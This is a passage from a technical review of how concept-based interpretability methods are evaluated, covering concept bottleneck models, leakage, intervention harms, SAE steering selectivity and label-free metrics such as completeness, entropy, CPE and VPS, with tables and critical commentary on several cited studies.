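An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues had it draw a jay and another bird with a yellow crown at the same time. They averaged the two drawing processes wherever the two were similar, strongly at first and then less and less, so that the crown carried over to the jay. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 in which a VLM detected the new attribute with the highest confidence. Four volunteers then checked samples, and the researchers dropped unreliable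 attributes and combinations. The final set has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 attributes, 17 of which are among the usual 112 concepts.

S⁺ is the share of images in which a model detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share in which it correctly leaves out the old one. The table shows 100% minus S⁻, which is how often a model still predicts the old attribute.

| Model | Predicts the new attribute | Still predicts the old one |
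|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 41% | 48% |
| CBM, joint training | 34% | 46% |
| CBM, independent, image labels | 33% | 26% |
| CBM, joint, image labels | 27% | 33% |
| CEM | 46% | 13% |
| Six models in *CBM-Bench* | 28–34% | 39–50% |
| People | 94% | 3% |

The two CBMs in the first rows have a concept accuracy of about 97% on ordinary CUB test images. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detects the new attribute less than half the time. They call this worse than chance, but chance is 50% only for a model that guesses "present" half the time. A model that randomly guessed "present" for 20% of concepts would detect 20% of new attributes.

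More tellingly, both of these CBMs predict the missing attribute more often than the visible one. A memorised species profile would favour the old attribute, while poor image quality alone would not obviously do so. Every blue jay in the training data has the label "blue crown", so training does not penalise a model for inferring the crown's colour from the rest of the bird. In one example from Bader and colleagues, a CBM gave the yellow-crowned jay exactly the same concept values as an ordinary blue jay.

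The models in *CBM-Bench* also favor the old attribute, and five of the six have a concept accuracy of at least 95% on CUB. The sixth, MCBM, varied so much between training runs that its average means little. The studies disagree mainly on CEM, which predicts the old attribute in 13% of images in one study and 48% in the other. The two CEMs also differ on ordinary CUB images, with concept accuracies of 81% and 96%, so they are probably not equivalent.

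Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model that perfectly looked up each species' attributes would detect 0% of new attributes and predict 100% of old ones, at least when the altered bird still looked like its species. In the volunteers' checks, the altered birds still looked like their species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species. Models trained on image labels also did poorly, although they had no fixed species profiles to learn from. Even general VLMs, which were not trained on CUB's concept labels, chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of images, compared with about 9% by chance. Models may favour typical attributes partly because they have seen very few unusual birds.

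### Errors in the training labels

Wrong labels can also damage the model itself. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) started with CUB's species labels and flipped a share of the training labels at random. They measured concept alignment, which is how well the model's internal representation of each concept matches the labels.

| Training labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Concept alignment | Species accuracy |
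|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 4.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the model can hardly identify any species, but its average concept accuracy of 85% still looks respectable. This average hides a drop to 40% accuracy for about 23% of concepts, while the rest stayed at about 99%.

Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous. They may instead be mainly the concepts that are present, since these make up a similar share of CUB's values. A model trained on noisy labels may predict "absent" too often, which would lower accuracy only slightly but greatly reduce F1.

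Changes to training can reduce the harm from wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, Park and colleagues raised species accuracy from 50% to 54% by using a method that favours solutions which still work after small changes to the network's weights. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training loss preserved concept AUC better than the usual one when 10% to 40% of labels were flipped. But random flips are a mild test, because the model can't learn a consistent shortcut from them as it can from species labels.

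### Concepts missing from the list

A label can also be missing because nobody put the concept on the list. Suppose the list in the two-concept example includes "red wing" but not "black bill". The detector's bill unit still detects black bills perfectly, but an evaluator can now compare it only with "red wing". Because the two concepts tend to occur together, the unit's F1 against the species labels for "red wing" is 0.68, and the evaluator would record it as a mediocre detector of red wings.

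This matters most for SAEs and other methods that find their own concepts, but it can also affect CUB models. The usual list of 112 concepts leaves out CUB's rarer attributes, and a rare attribute can be what distinguishes a species. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe CUB photographs using the full attribute list, and the participants often considered the removed attributes likely.

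### Concepts without a single true value

Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people, each of whom described two photographs. For each of CUB's 28 attribute groups, such as wing colour, participants chose the plausible options and gave each a probability. This produced 4,984 sets of graded labels.

If people treat the options in a group as mutually exclusive, the probabilities they give should add up to about 100%. The totals nearly always did for eye colour but varied much more for the colour of the upperparts, partly because a bird's back can have several colours, so more than one answer can be right. Size was also hard to judge. People differed widely in how well their stated confidence matched the species' usual attributes, and they rarely chose "buff" even when it fitted.

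These results probably exaggerate how ambiguous CUB is, because about half the photographs were ones that several trained models had misclassified. The participants' habits also affected the labels. Many of the probabilities were exactly 0%, 100% or the default of 50%.

Expert labels can have similar problems. Koh and colleagues also used knee x-rays from a medical study in which two radiologists assessed joint narrowing and a third settled some of their disagreements. Only one radiologist assessed each of the other concepts, such as bone spurs, so the data can't be used to measure how often a second would have disagreed. Radiologists didn't assess these other concepts in patients with no sign of arthritis, and the dataset used for the CBMs records the concepts as absent in those patients.

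Computing F1 requires a single yes-or-no label for each concept in each image, even when careful people disagree. Suppose two annotators each mark a concept in half the images and agree on 80% of the images. Scoring one against the other gives an F1 of 0.80, so a model that scores 0.80 against either of them may be as good as a person. Evaluators can measure this agreement only if at least two people label the same images, and CUB has one worker's labels for each photograph.

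## Interventions: whether a high score means a concept can be changed alone

F1, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are correlational. They show which units and concepts occur together on ordinary inputs, but not what the model would do if a unit had a different value.

Suppose a language model has a unit that is active for every sentence in the past tense and for no others, so its F1 for past tense is 1. Later layers might use the unit only to choose verb endings, they might use it for both tense and sentiment, or they might not use it at all because they get the tense from elsewhere. The unit's values would be the same in all three cases, and so would every score computed from them. An intervention can distinguish the cases by changing the unit and measuring the effect on the output.

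For SAEs, the scores also miss part of what determines the effects of steering. An SAE's encoder computes unit values from a model's activations, and its decoder turns them back into activations, using one vector for each unit. The metrics depend only on the encoder, but steering, which means changing a unit and letting the rest of the model run, also depends on the decoder's vectors. Replacing the decoder would change the effects of steering but leave all the scores the same.

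### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested whether good scores predict that a concept can be changed without changing others. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three and domain has four, for a total of 11.

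The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007. The researchers could make two values in the training data, such as "science" and "positive", as correlated as they wanted by including some combinations more often. They left the values uncorrelated in the test set. This matters because, as Joshi and colleagues showed, correlation between the true concepts can change the scores even if the units stay the same.

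They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). A ReLU SAE sets negative unit values to 0, and a Top-K SAE keeps only the k highest values. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. For comparison, they trained linear probes with the true labels.

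The probes matched the concepts best until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, when their performance fell sharply. The SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. For most kinds of SAE, predicting a concept well took about ten units.

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a unit would change only its own concept. If steering failed, they expected this to be because one unit out of ten has too little effect. But the high disentanglement score was weaker evidence than it seemed, since having many units can by itself raise a model's score.

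### Steering one unit at a time

For each concept value, the researchers chose the unit whose activity correlated with it most and set that unit to five times its highest value in the training data. With a linear decoder, this is the same as adding a multiple of one vector to the model's activations h:

h̃ = h + (5·mᵢ − fᵢ)·dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the unit's current value, mᵢ is its highest value in training, and dᵢ is its decoder vector. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in all 11 concept values. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in the probe's logit for value j after steering the unit for value i. The two scores are

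selectivityᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independenceᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

where j covers only the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is high if a unit mainly changes its own concept. Independence is high if the units for other concepts have little effect on this one.

Suppose steering the "science" unit raises the logit for "science" by 4. It also raises "past" by 1, lowers "present" by 1, and changes the three sentiment values by 1.5, −1 and −0.5. The side effects add up to 5 in absolute value, so selectivity is 4/5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means the total side effects are as large as the intended effect, and a perfectly selective unit would have an infinite score.

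The table gives the average selectivity, then the average independence, when the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29, 0.42 | 0.37, 0.50 |
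| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.36, 0.72 |

Contrary to expectation, steering generally moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also changed other concepts. A domain unit with a selectivity of 0.29 changes each of the seven other values by about half as much, on average, as the value it is supposed to control. At a selectivity of 0.84, the other values change by 17% as much on average. Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective.

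Mueller and colleagues take the best individual scores as a sign that each kind of SAE captures at least one concept selectively. This seems generous, since in 10 of the 12 settings even the most selective unit had side effects larger in total than its intended effect. The scoring is strict, though, because a shift from present to past tense counts twice, once for each value.

A poor choice of units to steer does not explain the result. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found almost no overlap between the units that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with units chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. These units had larger effects but were slightly less selective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the units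 with the highest statistical scores are not the best ones to steer. It suggests adding other units that represent parts of the same concept, which fits the low completeness here.

Steering at five times a unit's highest value takes the model far outside its normal range, where a probe trained on ordinary sentences could be misleading. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was no better than chance at predicting the other concepts, but only on ordinary sentences.

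### How units can avoid interacting and still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two units at once. They call two units disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the "science" unit raises "science" by 4 and "positive" by 1.5, while the "positive" unit raises "positive" by 3 and "science" by 0.5. If steering both raises each value by 4.5, the units are disjoint, but neither is selective because each changes the other's concept.

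In the experiment, the sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and both models, even when the training data were highly correlated. The side effects therefore come from each unit's own vector, not from interference between units. Steering adds one vector per unit, so if the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the effects will add up regardless of which concepts the vectors affect.

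For SSAEs, this result may follow automatically from the setup. They were trained on the final layer, where the concept probes also take their input. If steering took place there too, only a linear probe came after it, so the effects on the probe's logits had to add up exactly. The other SAEs are better evidence because several layers of the model came after the steering.

Given this result, training methods that aim for units with separate directions may not give those units separate effects on the model's output. Two units can have completely separate effects on a model's activations and still both change the sentiment of its output.

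### Why leakage can defeat a correction

In a standard CBM, overwriting one concept score leaves the other scores unchanged, so the kind of side effects Mueller and colleagues measured cannot appear in the scores. Side effects can still occur through leakage, because overwriting a score also overwrites any extra information it contains.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. One of its concepts is tumour grade, or how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the concept list, so the model may learn to store this information in the grade score. Suppose high-grade tumours usually get a score of 0.80 if the cancer has not spread and 0.95 if it has. If a doctor corrects a mistaken score to 1, meaning only that the grade is high, the label predictor may respond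 as if the cancer had spread.

Parisini and colleagues consider performance under intervention the only robust indicator of whether a CBM is interpretable. By this standard, high concept accuracy is not enough, because the doctor's correction also has to affect the recommendation as tumour grade should.

### Minimal bottlenecks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. A CBM has to predict each concept from its unit, but nothing requires the unit to exclude other information. Their minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), a design that *CBM-Bench* also tested, adds a penalty for this. Leaving out constant factors, it minimises

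L_Y + β·L_C + γ·Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the value that the encoder computes for unit j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With a large γ, all images with a red wing get nearly the same "red wing" value, which leaves little room for other information. Random noise added to each unit hides the small differences that remain. A user intervenes by setting the unit to 3 or −3, so the percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used is not needed.

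To test the design, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list and measured how much the units revealed about them. For a hidden factor n, their leakage score is

[H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n)

This is the share of the uncertainty about n that the units z remove beyond what the true concepts c already remove. In Shapes3D, the task was to name the object's shape, the listed concepts were its colour and size, and the score tested for the hidden floor and wall colours. In CUB, the listed concepts were twelve groups of attributes, and the score tested for the others.

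| Model | Leakage, Shapes3D | Task accuracy, Shapes3D | Leakage, CUB | Task accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In Shapes3D, shape is statistically independent of colour and size, so a model that encoded only the listed concepts would predict which of the four shapes was present correctly about 25% of the time. The standard CBM was always right, so its units must have contained the shape. The same is true of the MCBM with a low γ, although its leakage score is only 2.5%. The score did not reflect this leakage because it tested for floor and wall colour, not for shape.

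On CUB, most differences in leakage between models were no larger than the variation between training runs. Concept accuracy was about 96% for every model, so it does not distinguish them either.

Almudévar and colleagues then replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. On CUB and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard CBM's error. MCBMs with a low or medium γ benefited most from corrections. Part of this advantage could come from MCBMs having a well-defined value to enter. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, every model had little leakage and corrections worked about equally well for all of them, which suggests that leakage was the main cause of the difference.

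The oracle impurity score (OIS) tracked the measured leakage more closely than disentanglement did on four of the five datasets, but each comparison involved only a few models.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* proposes a related penalty that limits how much information the concept scores contain about the image while preserving information about the task label. It reports better predictions and more reliable interventions. Almudévar and colleagues, by contrast, expect accuracy to fall when the concept list is incomplete. They do not see this as a fault, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the list.

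### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, rejects that trade-off. It argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that few people will use a model that is much less accurate than necessary. It also points out that if the list omits something the task needs, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers either.

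The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the model's extra information includes everything about the task that the true concepts leave out. Localisation means that the task-relevant information about each concept is in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. In the cancer example, the model would store the spread of the cancer in a separate unit, so correcting the tumour grade would not erase it.

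To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error after the true values have replaced all the concept scores. This teaches the label predictor to work with corrected scores. The main test used a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM, which has little leakage, with a hybrid CBM that has 500 extra units without concept labels.

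| Model | Concept AUC | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, 22 concepts | 0.939 | 47.6% |
| Hybrid CBM, 22 concepts and 500 extra units | 0.937 | 73.3% |

The hybrid model was also more accurate throughout the intervention test, and its accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected. Without the new term, large hybrid CBMs and some other leaky models hardly benefited from corrections. The paper therefore concludes that leakage can be harmful but doesn't have to be.

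Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models use concepts. Both have linear label predictors, so each species has a weight for every unit. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species belonged to the same concepts in both models. The overlap was 4.5 for two independent CBMs from different training runs, but only 2.0 for the independent CBM and a hybrid CBM trained without the new term.

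This shows that the hybrid model uses the listed concepts in a familiar way, but not that they account for most of its decision. Hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the size of a weight also depends on the scale of its unit. The extra units must matter a lot, since the hybrid model is 26 percentage points more accurate with almost the same concept AUC.

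The paper describes steering an SAE unit as a form of benign leakage, because the model keeps all its other information while one unit holds the concept. The results of Mueller and colleagues are a reason for caution, since their units seemed to hold separate concepts until the researchers changed the units.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

A user is unlikely to check every concept in a long list. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, therefore studied what happens after only some corrections. Their team includes both Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, who worked with Parisini on the leakage scores. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

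η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the average loss before any. The intervention is harmful if η(S) is above 0.

A correction can provably increase the loss by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The two conditions limit where information is stored, but not how the label predictor responds when one part of the representation changes and the rest stays the same.

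Suppose, for example, that a model recommends the strength of a treatment by adding a tumour's grade to the value of an extra unit, and that the correct total for a patient is 3. The model underestimates the grade as 2 instead of 3, but the extra unit has learned to compensate by adding 1. If a doctor corrects the grade to 3, the total becomes 4 and the recommendation is wrong.

For CUB, Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. Correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198 without special training, but reduced it by 0.0019 with the position paper's training term. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, the loss rose above its level before any correction at least once in 91.2% of the orders.

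They then added a second term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% figure overstates the harm because it counts even tiny increases in loss. But each loss is an average over many images, so a correction that is harmless on average can still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Some of the harm may also come from implausible combinations of concepts. If a user marks a bird as large before removing "medium size", the label predictor briefly receives both sizes. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which can arise even when the concept list is complete.

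Harm was greater when the concept lists left out more of what the task needed. In a separate constructed test, it also rose as the task depended more on concepts outside the list. These results partly support both sides, because when lists are incomplete, leakage improves accuracy most and corrections are least reliable.

The two sides look for different evidence. Almudévar and colleagues treat information in a unit beyond its concept as a fault in itself, because changing the unit then changes more than the concept. Parisini and colleagues check whether a model loses accuracy when it receives the true concepts. The position paper would count a leaky model as worse only if it failed a test specified in advance, such as whether it becomes more accurate as users correct more concepts. Verghese and colleagues make that test stricter by requiring that no partial set of corrections increases the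 loss.

Even passing this stricter test would not prove that a user can change only the chosen concept. A correction that also erases other information can still lower task loss if fixing the concept helps more than losing the other information hurts. All these CBM studies also simulated corrections by copying the true labels, so they did not test corrections by people, who might make mistakes.

### Side effects on concepts that nobody labelled

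Interventions reveal more than correlational scores, but they still depend on a list of known concepts. Mueller and colleagues could detect a change in sentiment because they had sentiment labels to train a probe. If steering the "science" unit also made sentences more formal, their scores would not include that change. Labelling formality as a fifth concept could lower a unit's selectivity but not raise it, because it would add another side effect to the denominator. A selectivity score is therefore an upper limit on what the unit would score if more concepts were added to the list, and scores based on different lists are not directly comparable.

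The leakage test of Almudévar and colleagues has the same limit. They could look for hidden floor colours because the dataset recorded them, and they note that hidden factors are unknown in real applications. They suggest using OIS or disentanglement instead, but both need labels for the listed concepts and can miss information unrelated to those concepts.

Some steering studies do not measure side effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which uses the geometry of an SAE to predict how easily its units can be steered, leaves them to future work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures them without concept labels, by calculating how much steering changes a model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This can detect side effects that nobody thought to label. But it measures only the total change, so it cannot distinguish a harmless change of wording from a change of sentiment.

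## Scores that need no concept labels

F1 and the DCI scores cannot assess a unit for an unlabelled concept, such as wet feathers. Without concept labels, researchers can still test whether the concepts together are enough for the task, whether the images that activate a unit look alike, or whether the units represent different directions in a network's activations. The first test does need task labels, such as the bird's species.

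### Recovering predictions from concepts

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is a measure of task sufficiency for a trained network f. The first part of the network, Φ, turns an input into activations, and the second part, h, turns the activations into class probabilities. A concept is a direction in the activations. The concept's score for a piece of the input, such as an image patch, is the similarity between that direction and the patch's activations, with low values set to 0.

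Let v(x) be all the concept scores for an input x. The evaluator trains a small network g to rebuild the activations from v(x), and then passes the result through h:

η = (max over g of acc[h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (acc[f(x)] − a_r)

Here acc is accuracy on the task labels and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Using h makes the score specific to the network under study, because the concepts have to supply the information its later layers use. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, also describe a version that leaves the network out and measures how well the concepts predict the task labels in a dataset.

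In one experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and four automatically discovered concepts had an η of 0.97. Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, the concept scores alone must have allowed about 89%. The meaning of the concepts is less clear. In the passages closest to one concept, the most frequent words were "movies", "like" and "see".

Yeh and colleagues note that if concepts score highly but make no sense to people, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain. Their concept-discovery method therefore also rewards concepts that closely resemble their nearest patches and differ from one another.

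The test images contained up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape those patches shared. With the new method, people identified all five relevant shapes. With ACE, an older method that clusters similar patches, they identified only three, although their answers agreed on an average of 4.6 of the five concepts. People can therefore agree on what a concept shows even when it is irrelevant to the task or repeats another concept.

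### Adding and removing concepts

*CBM-Bench* has a related measure that it calls output completeness. It starts with the utility of each concept k:

u(k) = average of |s(x) − s₋ₖ(x)|

where s(x) is the logit for the correct class and s₋ₖ(x) is the same logit after concept k has been set to 0. The benchmark ranks the concepts by utility separately for each class. Setting them to 0 in this order gives the deletion curve, the removal test from the earlier comparison of six CBMs. An insertion curve starts with every concept at 0 and restores them in the same order, so a large area under it means that a few concepts carry most of the evidence.

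The ranking affects the result because it depends on the true class. On CUB, the standard CBM averaged 74% accuracy along its insertion curve but was only 70% accurate with all its concepts. This is probably because restoring the concepts most useful for crows only in pictures of crows gives the model information about the true class. The value 0 also means different things in different models. For an SAE unit it means "inactive", but in an MCBM, whose units have targets of 3 and −3, it is halfway between "present" and "absent".

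### Roman law and random strings

Meaningless concepts can also be enough for a task. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using two absurd concept lists. One contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, and the other 2,500 random strings, such as "hboxpfschan". CBMs with a linear encoder and a linear label predictor were more than 85% accurate with either list.

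A linear classifier that used the image features directly was 91.3% accurate. If we take this classifier as the full model and 1% as the accuracy of guessing, the task sufficiency of the random strings is at least (85 − 1)/(91.3 − 1), or 0.93.

A VLM turns any string into a vector, and the similarity between an image and that vector carries a little information about the image. Thousands of such similarities together can preserve most of the information in the image features. If z is the vector of image features, W_c the encoder and W_f the label predictor, the output is W_f·W_c·z. The product W_f·W_c is a single matrix, so the model can learn nearly the same classifier whatever the concepts are called. Label-free CBM has this structure.

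Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0, between two linear layers in the encoder. The choice of concepts then mattered much more, and accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. They argue that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. But the model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate, so the model with random strings must still have been about 60% accurate, far above the 1% expected from guessing.

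### Measuring the relevance of a concept list

To detect irrelevant lists before training, Tapli and colleagues proposed an entropy score:

1. Use a VLM to compute the similarity between each image and every concept on the list, and standardise the values.
2. Keep the 100 highest values for each image and convert them to probabilities p_k with a softmax.
3. Compute H = −Σₖ p_k · ln p_k and average it over the images.

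A relevant list should contain a few concepts that fit each image much better than the rest, which gives a low entropy. The maximum is ln 100, or about 4.605, when all 100 concepts fit equally well. With SAIL as the VLM, relevant concepts for ImageNet100 had an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to about 39 equally strong concepts, while Roman law terms had 4.50, equivalent to about 90. A second version of the score first averages the similarities within each class, so it needs task labels.

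The table shows the first version for four VLMs. Each cell gives the entropy of the relevant concepts, followed by the entropy of the Roman law terms. Places365 contains photographs of different kinds of places.

| VLM | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660, 4.504 | 4.305, 4.491 | 3.077, 4.505 |
| CLIP | 4.479, 4.480 | 4.456, 4.422 | 4.482, 4.472 |
| FLAIR | 4.545, 4.511 | 4.459, 4.533 | 4.534, 4.531 |
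| SigLIP | 4.494, 4.534 | 4.463, 4.534 | 4.512, 4.539 |

Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear and consistent, but it is so only for SAIL. With CLIP, Roman law terms appear slightly more relevant to birds than CUB's own attributes. Across CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP, the Roman law terms have the lower entropy in four of nine comparisons.

They also used the score to clean a list in which a quarter of the concepts were random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed with the help of the score, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. These figures are hard to interpret, because random removal should have given about 25%.

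Even with a suitable VLM, low entropy shows only that a few concepts stand out, not that they are correct. Good concepts can also have high entropy if the list contains many near-synonyms, such as "red wing" and "reddish wing".

### Comparing the images that activate a unit

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a unit most and crop each one to the part that matters for the unit. A second model, such as CLIP, then converts the crops into vectors. The average of these vectors represents the unit, so an evaluator can compare it with other units or search for it with a phrase. The crops' vectors can also show whether the unit responds to one kind of thing.

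*CBM-Bench* measures this with a label-free version of its semantic coherence score. For each image that activates a unit, the benchmark sets the negative values in the attribution map to 0 and divides by the total to get weights p_i. Another image network, DINOv2, supplies a vector F_i for each position, and the weighted average describes the highlighted region:

v = Σᵢ p_i · F_i, u = v / ‖v‖

Semantic coherence is the average similarity u_a · u_b over all pairs of images a and b. It is 1 if all the highlighted regions have the same vector.

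However, units can have the same low average for different reasons. Suppose a unit is most active for eight pictures of bird heads and seven of boats, with a similarity of 0.9 between pictures of the same kind and 0.1 between the two kinds. Its coherence is 0.47. A vague unit whose 15 pictures all have a pairwise similarity of 0.47 gets the same score, although only the first unit has two distinct meanings. Researchers call a unit with more than one meaning polysemantic and a unit with one meaning monosemantic.

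### Counting meanings with words

Concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, uses language to detect multiple meanings. A VLM looks at the 15 image patches that best represent a unit and describes each one with three short terms. Its instructions tell it to look for properties that at least five patches share, including objects, colours, textures and shapes. A language model then merges terms with the same meaning. If p_i is the share of the descriptions that use term i, and n is the number of different terms, then

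CPE = −Σᵢ p_i · ln p_i / ln n

This formula can give very consistent units too high a score. If all 15 patches get the description "shark, blue, water", each term has a share of one third and CPE is 1, the maximum. Yu and colleagues therefore add invented terms, each counted once, until there are at least 15 terms in total. In this example, the three real terms then have shares of 15/57 each, the 12 invented terms have shares of 1/57 each, and CPE falls to 0.70.

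A unit with perfectly consistent descriptions can therefore still score 0.70. For the unit that responds to bird heads and boats, CPE is 0.85 if each kind of picture always gets the same three terms and the two kinds share no terms. The unit with two meanings scores higher, as it should, but a score of 0.70 or 0.80 alone is not evidence that a unit has several meanings.

### Counting meanings with clusters

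*CBM-Bench* proposes the visual polysemanticity score (VPS) as an alternative. It uses the DINOv2 vectors of a unit's 15 most activating images and divides them into two to six clusters. For each image, let a be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

For each unit, the benchmark tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the highest silhouette score, s*. VPS is the share of units for which s* is at least a threshold τ. The unit with heads and boats has an s* of about 0.67, while the vague unit has 0 because all its images are equally far apart. VPS therefore distinguishes the two units, but it counts the vague one as having a single meaning.

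This matters for the results on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs that often show several objects. The table uses a threshold of 0.10. The nested SAEs, called Matryoshka SAEs, learn groups of units from coarse to fine.

| Model | Source of concepts | VPS | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | Nested SAE | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | Clusters of image segments | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | Nested SAE | 39% | 0.35 |
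| Discover-then-Name | Ordinary SAE | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP with visual prompts | 65% | 0.16 |

D-CBM and Discover-then-Name have about the same coherence, but D-CBM has a much lower VPS, so some of its units may be vague instead of having one clear meaning. MSAE's low VPS is better evidence of clear meanings because MSAE also has the highest coherence. The threshold is also lenient, because clustering picks the best split and can therefore give a slightly positive silhouette score even when the images form no real groups.

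### Comparing directions

Dictionary disentanglement uses only the vectors in an SAE's decoder, so it needs no images either. After scaling these vectors to length 1, *CBM-Bench* computes, for each unit i of K,

DI(i) = 1 − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of max(0, dᵢ·dⱼ)

and averages the result over all units. This has nothing in common with the disentanglement score in DCI except the name. Suppose an SAE has just two units, which are identical and respond only to red wings. DCI disentanglement can be 1, because neither unit helps predict any other concept, but dictionary disentanglement is 0. Conversely, two units with perpendicular directions have a dictionary disentanglement of 1 even if each responds to both red wings and black bills.

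All three SAE-based models in the benchmark had high scores, but this is weak evidence that training gave them distinct units. MSAE and Discover-then-Name each have 6,144 units in a 768-dimensional space. Random directions in that space would score about 0.986, because they are nearly perpendicular on average. Giving every unit an exact duplicate would lower the score by only about 0.0002, because each unit's similarity to its duplicate is averaged with more than 6,000 others. Each unit's highest similarity to any other unit would be a better test for duplicates.

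### The disagreement over CPE

Yu and colleagues report that CPE matched human judgments on 75% of 300 pairs of units. *CBM-Bench* found that CPE rated all five label-free models as highly polysemantic and ranked CFM and MSAE among the worst. User studies in earlier papers on these models had suggested instead that their units mostly have one meaning. *CBM-Bench* suggests that different-looking things can get the same description and that the result depends on how the evaluator cuts out the highlighted regions. The invented terms may also help explain why every model scored high, but probably not why CFM and MSAE ranked badly.

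*CBM-Bench* also ran its own study, which differed from that of Yu and colleagues in several ways.

| | Yu and colleagues | *CBM-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 300 pairs of units | 60 single concepts |
| Participants | Three for each pair | 45 in total |
| Task | Choose the unit with more common properties | Judge how polysemantic a concept is |
| CPE | 75% agreement | Rank correlation of 0.18 |
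| VPS | Not tested | Rank correlation of 0.51 |

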